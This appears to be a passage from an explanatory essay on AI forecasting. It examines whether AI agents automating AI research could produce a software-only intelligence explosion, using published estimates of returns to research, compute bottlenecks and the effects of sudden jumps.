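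The rise of coding agents also bears on the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano argues that sudden gains are rare in a competitive industry because companies do not leave easy improvements unused. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares leaving an easy improvement unused to a company forgetting to set up a sales department and selling almost nothing until it did. At the start of 2026, OpenAI was spending at most 1% of its research compute on coding agents. By the summer, the agents were part of most researchers' daily work.

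OpenAI may have overlooked a valuable use, but more likely earlier agents were not worth running on that scale. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, average daily token output per active researcher was more than twice the highest level reached with GPT-5.5. Better models seem to have caused much of the increase in compute, so subtracting all of that compute would understate how much difference the better models made.

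## What do compute-adjusted series say about a software-only intelligence explosion?

OpenAI's coding agents help its researchers build the next model, which may in turn make a better agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that handing more development work to AI is already speeding up the company's research, though no system can yet design its own successor unaided. If this feedback became strong enough, AI might improve its own software ever faster without more chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. A compute-adjusted series seems like the right one to use for this scenario, because it assumes fixed hardware and a raw series includes gains from bigger computers.

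Whether a software-only intelligence explosion looks possible can depend on the rate of software progress in a compute-adjusted series. In one model, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself if software improves threefold a year, but may be strong enough at tenfold. However, developers made the measured gains while their compute was growing, and nobody knows how much of that progress they could have made on fixed hardware.

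### A condition for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement around the loop. Better software produces a more capable model from the same training compute. The more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort improves the software again. Meanwhile, further improvements get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips if

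return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software > 1

| Term | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Long-run percentage gain in software efficiency from 1% more research effort | 1 |
| Response of research effort to capability | Percentage gain in research effort when the best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | about 9% |
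| Response of capability to software | ECI points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7 | 6.5 |

If the product is below one, each round of improvements adds less research effort than the next round requires, so growth slows. If it is exactly one, software improves at a steady exponential rate. If it is above one, the growth rate rises as long as the three terms stay high enough.

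The return to research is estimated by comparing the historical growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to the 2024 estimate for language models. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each. Cunningham and colleagues assume research effort has also tripled each year, since staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Because the two growth rates are then equal, the estimated return is 1.

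The figure of 6.5 comes from the slope of ECI scores against training compute, on the assumption that doubling software efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute. Either doubling adds about 4.5 points to the ECI score. With a return of 1, a company whose software has doubled in efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same rate. The 4.5 points supply that effort if each point makes research about 15% more productive. (These percentages are differences in natural logarithms, so 15% means a factor of e^0.15, or 1.16.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

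The estimate of 9% comes from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 48%, and the product of the three terms is 0.56.

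Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Speeding up engineers also raises total research effort by less than the survey suggests, because experiments still need compute. But the latest ECI points probably help research more than the earlier ones did, so the current response may be larger than the average.

Their paper offers another way to estimate this term, by multiplying the share of research spending used to run AI models by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. The factor converts an improvement in the models into an equivalent increase in their number. For the term to reach 15% by this method, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running models, but no company publishes that share.

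An experiment by METR suggests that simply running more agents brings limited gains. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly as spending rose.

In a METR (2026) piece about an earlier version, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

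### Changing the rate of software progress

The 15% threshold depends on software efficiency having tripled each year, but published estimates of that rate vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate thresholds for other rates, but we can do so by changing only that rate in their formula.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Basis | Return to research | Required gain in effort per ECI point | Does 9% meet it? |
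|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.37 | 42% | No |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier training runs | 0.68 | 23% | No |
| 3-fold | Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% | No |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

The conclusion about a software-only intelligence explosion changes at a rate of about sevenfold a year. That threshold is close to the middle of the published estimates for language models, but their error ranges extend far in both directions, so existing data cannot settle whether the actual rate is above or below it.

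However, the tenfold row probably makes the condition look too easy to meet. If software efficiency rose tenfold a year and the response of capability to compute stayed at 6.5, software alone would add 15 ECI points a year, and fivefold growth in training compute would add another 10. The best score has risen by only about 14 points a year since September 2024, so software progress that fast and a response that steep cannot both be right.

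Suppose software and fivefold compute growth together produced those 14 points, in proportion to their logarithms. At tenfold software progress, the response of capability falls from 6.5 to 3.6, and the required gain in research effort rises from 7% to 13%, which is more than the estimated 9%. At 1.5-fold progress, the requirement is 39%. If training compute had contributed nothing, as might be nearly true of some recent models, the requirement would be about 8%, and the estimated 9% would just meet it.

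Software may now be improving faster partly because companies are using much more AI labour. If so, combining a recent estimate of software progress with an older estimate of growth in research effort would overstate the return to research.

### What if AI did all the research?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler case in which AI has taken over all AI research. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the automated workforce, so the last two terms of the condition multiply to one and only the return to research matters. The estimates it uses for that return come from three areas of AI research and range from 1.2 to 1.9.

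They average the underlying estimates and calculate that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But the error ranges for two of the three estimates extend below 1, where progress would slow.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does not assume full automation and splits the condition for an explosion in two. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold up the rest. The compute needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough that a fixed stock of chips isn't spread too thinly over the newly automated tasks. Both returns must exceed one, and the lower one sets the long-run pace. Tadepalli puts the return at 3.45 for automation and just 1.07 for reducing the compute needed to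 run AI.

Both returns exceed one in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are meant to span the published evidence. The result's sensitivity to how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run is more informative. An explosion never happens in the fifth of draws where running costs fall most slowly, but it happens in 85% of the fifth where they fall fastest.

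The 1.07 figure combines four different estimates. In one, the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science exam falls 3.2-fold a year, which alone would give a return of about 1.36. At the other extreme, the part of Gundlach and colleagues' measured gain that does not depend on scale grows by only about 9% a year, which would give a return of 0.1. That is too strict a measure of what fixed hardware allows, since a scale-dependent method such as the Transformer can still help at a fixed scale. Still, the estimated return depends heavily on which past gains we count.

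### Gains made while compute was growing

Even a correctly adjusted series may be a poor guide to a software-only intelligence explosion, because some past software gains appeared only as training runs grew. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make estimates of the return to research too high, and that the return would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equations, where C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is training compute. The usual assumption is

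C = A × T

Better software then always helps, whatever the amount of compute. Their extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better software helps only until A reaches T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. Capability no longer responds to better software, so the feedback loop stops, however good the AI researchers are.

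Reality is probably somewhere between the two equations, and we may not be able to tell where from the past. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Such methods may exist even though companies have had little reason to look for them.

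Forethought argues that scale dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. It could be less likely because past progress was slower at fixed compute. If software efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every eight, the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' formula rises from about 16% to 26%. Even the 13-month figure may be too optimistic, because almost all the gain behind it came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which a company that already uses Transformers cannot do again.

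One reason to think an explosion is more likely is that larger computers may make new kinds of methods worthwhile. Forethought imagines training runs growing from about 10^27 FLOP to 10^32. An explosion that began at the larger scale might draw on many methods that would have been useless at the smaller one. The slow progress measured on small machines would then be a poor guide to progress on large ones, which could be much faster.

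This second argument matters most if an explosion starts after a large build-up of hardware. Once the explosion starts, compute is fixed again, so larger scales don't become available. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect an explosion on today's hardware, unless researchers have explored only a small part of what that hardware allows. That may well be the case, because frontier compute has grown so quickly that nobody has worked at any one scale for long.

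### Methods people have not found

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that he now thinks a software-only intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, though he does not rule it out. Earlier analyses often assumed threefold software progress a year, and replacing that with his own guess of tenfold makes an explosion look more likely. But those analyses also credited research effort with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for that makes an explosion look less likely. Ho gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year.

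Ho's main reason is that continued progress on fixed compute would require either many new improvements that work at any scale or a few that are very powerful at the current scale. If such improvements were easy to find, he argues, people would probably have found them already. But AIs doing the research might find what people have missed, especially if they were much more numerous or more talented than human researchers.

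Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that AI researchers as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's models. A search for better methods on that scale would be so different from anything in the past that we could infer little about its prospects from human failures. But more searching cannot find methods that do not exist, and the agents in METR's test soon stopped finding improvements.

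Better data might get around the limit on training compute. Ho suggests that AI systems could keep improving by building better exercises for reinforcement learning, which would probably work best in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which AI improves quickly at the kinds of work needed for AI research but not at most other economically useful tasks. A self-sustaining loop might then transform AI research well before it transformed the wider economy.

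### Experiments still need compute

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If final training runs take about a tenth of a company's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the other nine-tenths would be enough for nine experiments as large as those runs combined, or 900 experiments a hundredth of that size. Twenty million AI researchers could propose far more experiments than the same chips could run. Running the researchers would also use some of the compute.

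How much this matters depends on whether clever planning can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In the paper's main model, the two are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on fixed compute. In a second model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity is close to zero, and extra researchers achieve little without extra compute.

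The data do not show which model is right. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have achieved little. However, researchers have for years used small training runs to predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues think AI researchers might improve those predictions, make experiments cheaper or favour ideas that need fewer experiments.

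In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, software progress depends only on experiment compute, and research effort does not respond to capability. Tadepalli's new model makes the opposite simplification and leaves out experiment compute. Its 49% figure therefore assumes that chips for experiments never run short, and a model that included them would probably give a lower one.

The time each trip around the feedback loop takes is a further limit. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI capability could head towards infinity in a finite time only if this time shrank rapidly towards zero. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much they can gain this way. Progress could still be faster than exponential without approaching Ord's extreme case.

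### A jump or a steady rate

The condition for an explosion is about how fast software improves, so a single jump does not satisfy it. Suppose a new method makes a company's software ten times more efficient overnight, and that the three terms equal Cunningham and colleagues' estimates. The company's best model gains 15 ECI points, and research effort rises 3.7-fold. But the next improvements are harder to find, so progress then slows, because effort would have to rise tenfold to keep software improving at its previous rate.

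Many of the jumps in AI history produced systems that did not help with AI research. AlphaGo was much stronger than earlier programs after adjusting for compute, but it could not help DeepMind's researchers find their next method. A large compute-adjusted jump in a game shows that software can improve abruptly, but not whether the improved software would speed up its own development.

A jump could still start an explosion if it changed one of the terms. For example, a new method might let AI choose research directions as well as write code, raising the gain in research effort from 9% to 20% per point. Under Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions, the product would rise from 0.56 to 1.3. Even a jump that left the terms unchanged at first could bring the threshold closer if research effort responds more strongly to capability gains as capability rises. At the recent pace of 14 points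 a year, a 15-point jump would remove about a year of warning.

Jumps also make the return to research harder to estimate. Two fields could each triple their research effort every year for six years and end up with software 729 times more efficient. One might get there by tripling efficiency every year, and the other by improving it 20% a year and making a single 244-fold breakthrough. The formula gives both a return of 1. Without the breakthrough, the second field's return is only 0.17, so its future progress depends on whether another breakthrough is coming.

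Gundlach and colleagues describe progress in language models as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes, a pattern closer to the second field than the first. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the growth rate having been fairly steady. The fitted trend is steady, but the discoveries behind it may have come at uneven intervals.

A burst of rapid progress can also end quickly if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that each cost $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of one of them a hundredfold. The total only falls from $2 million to $1.01 million. Improving that stage further can save at most another $10,000, so progress then depends on whether AI can also improve the other one.
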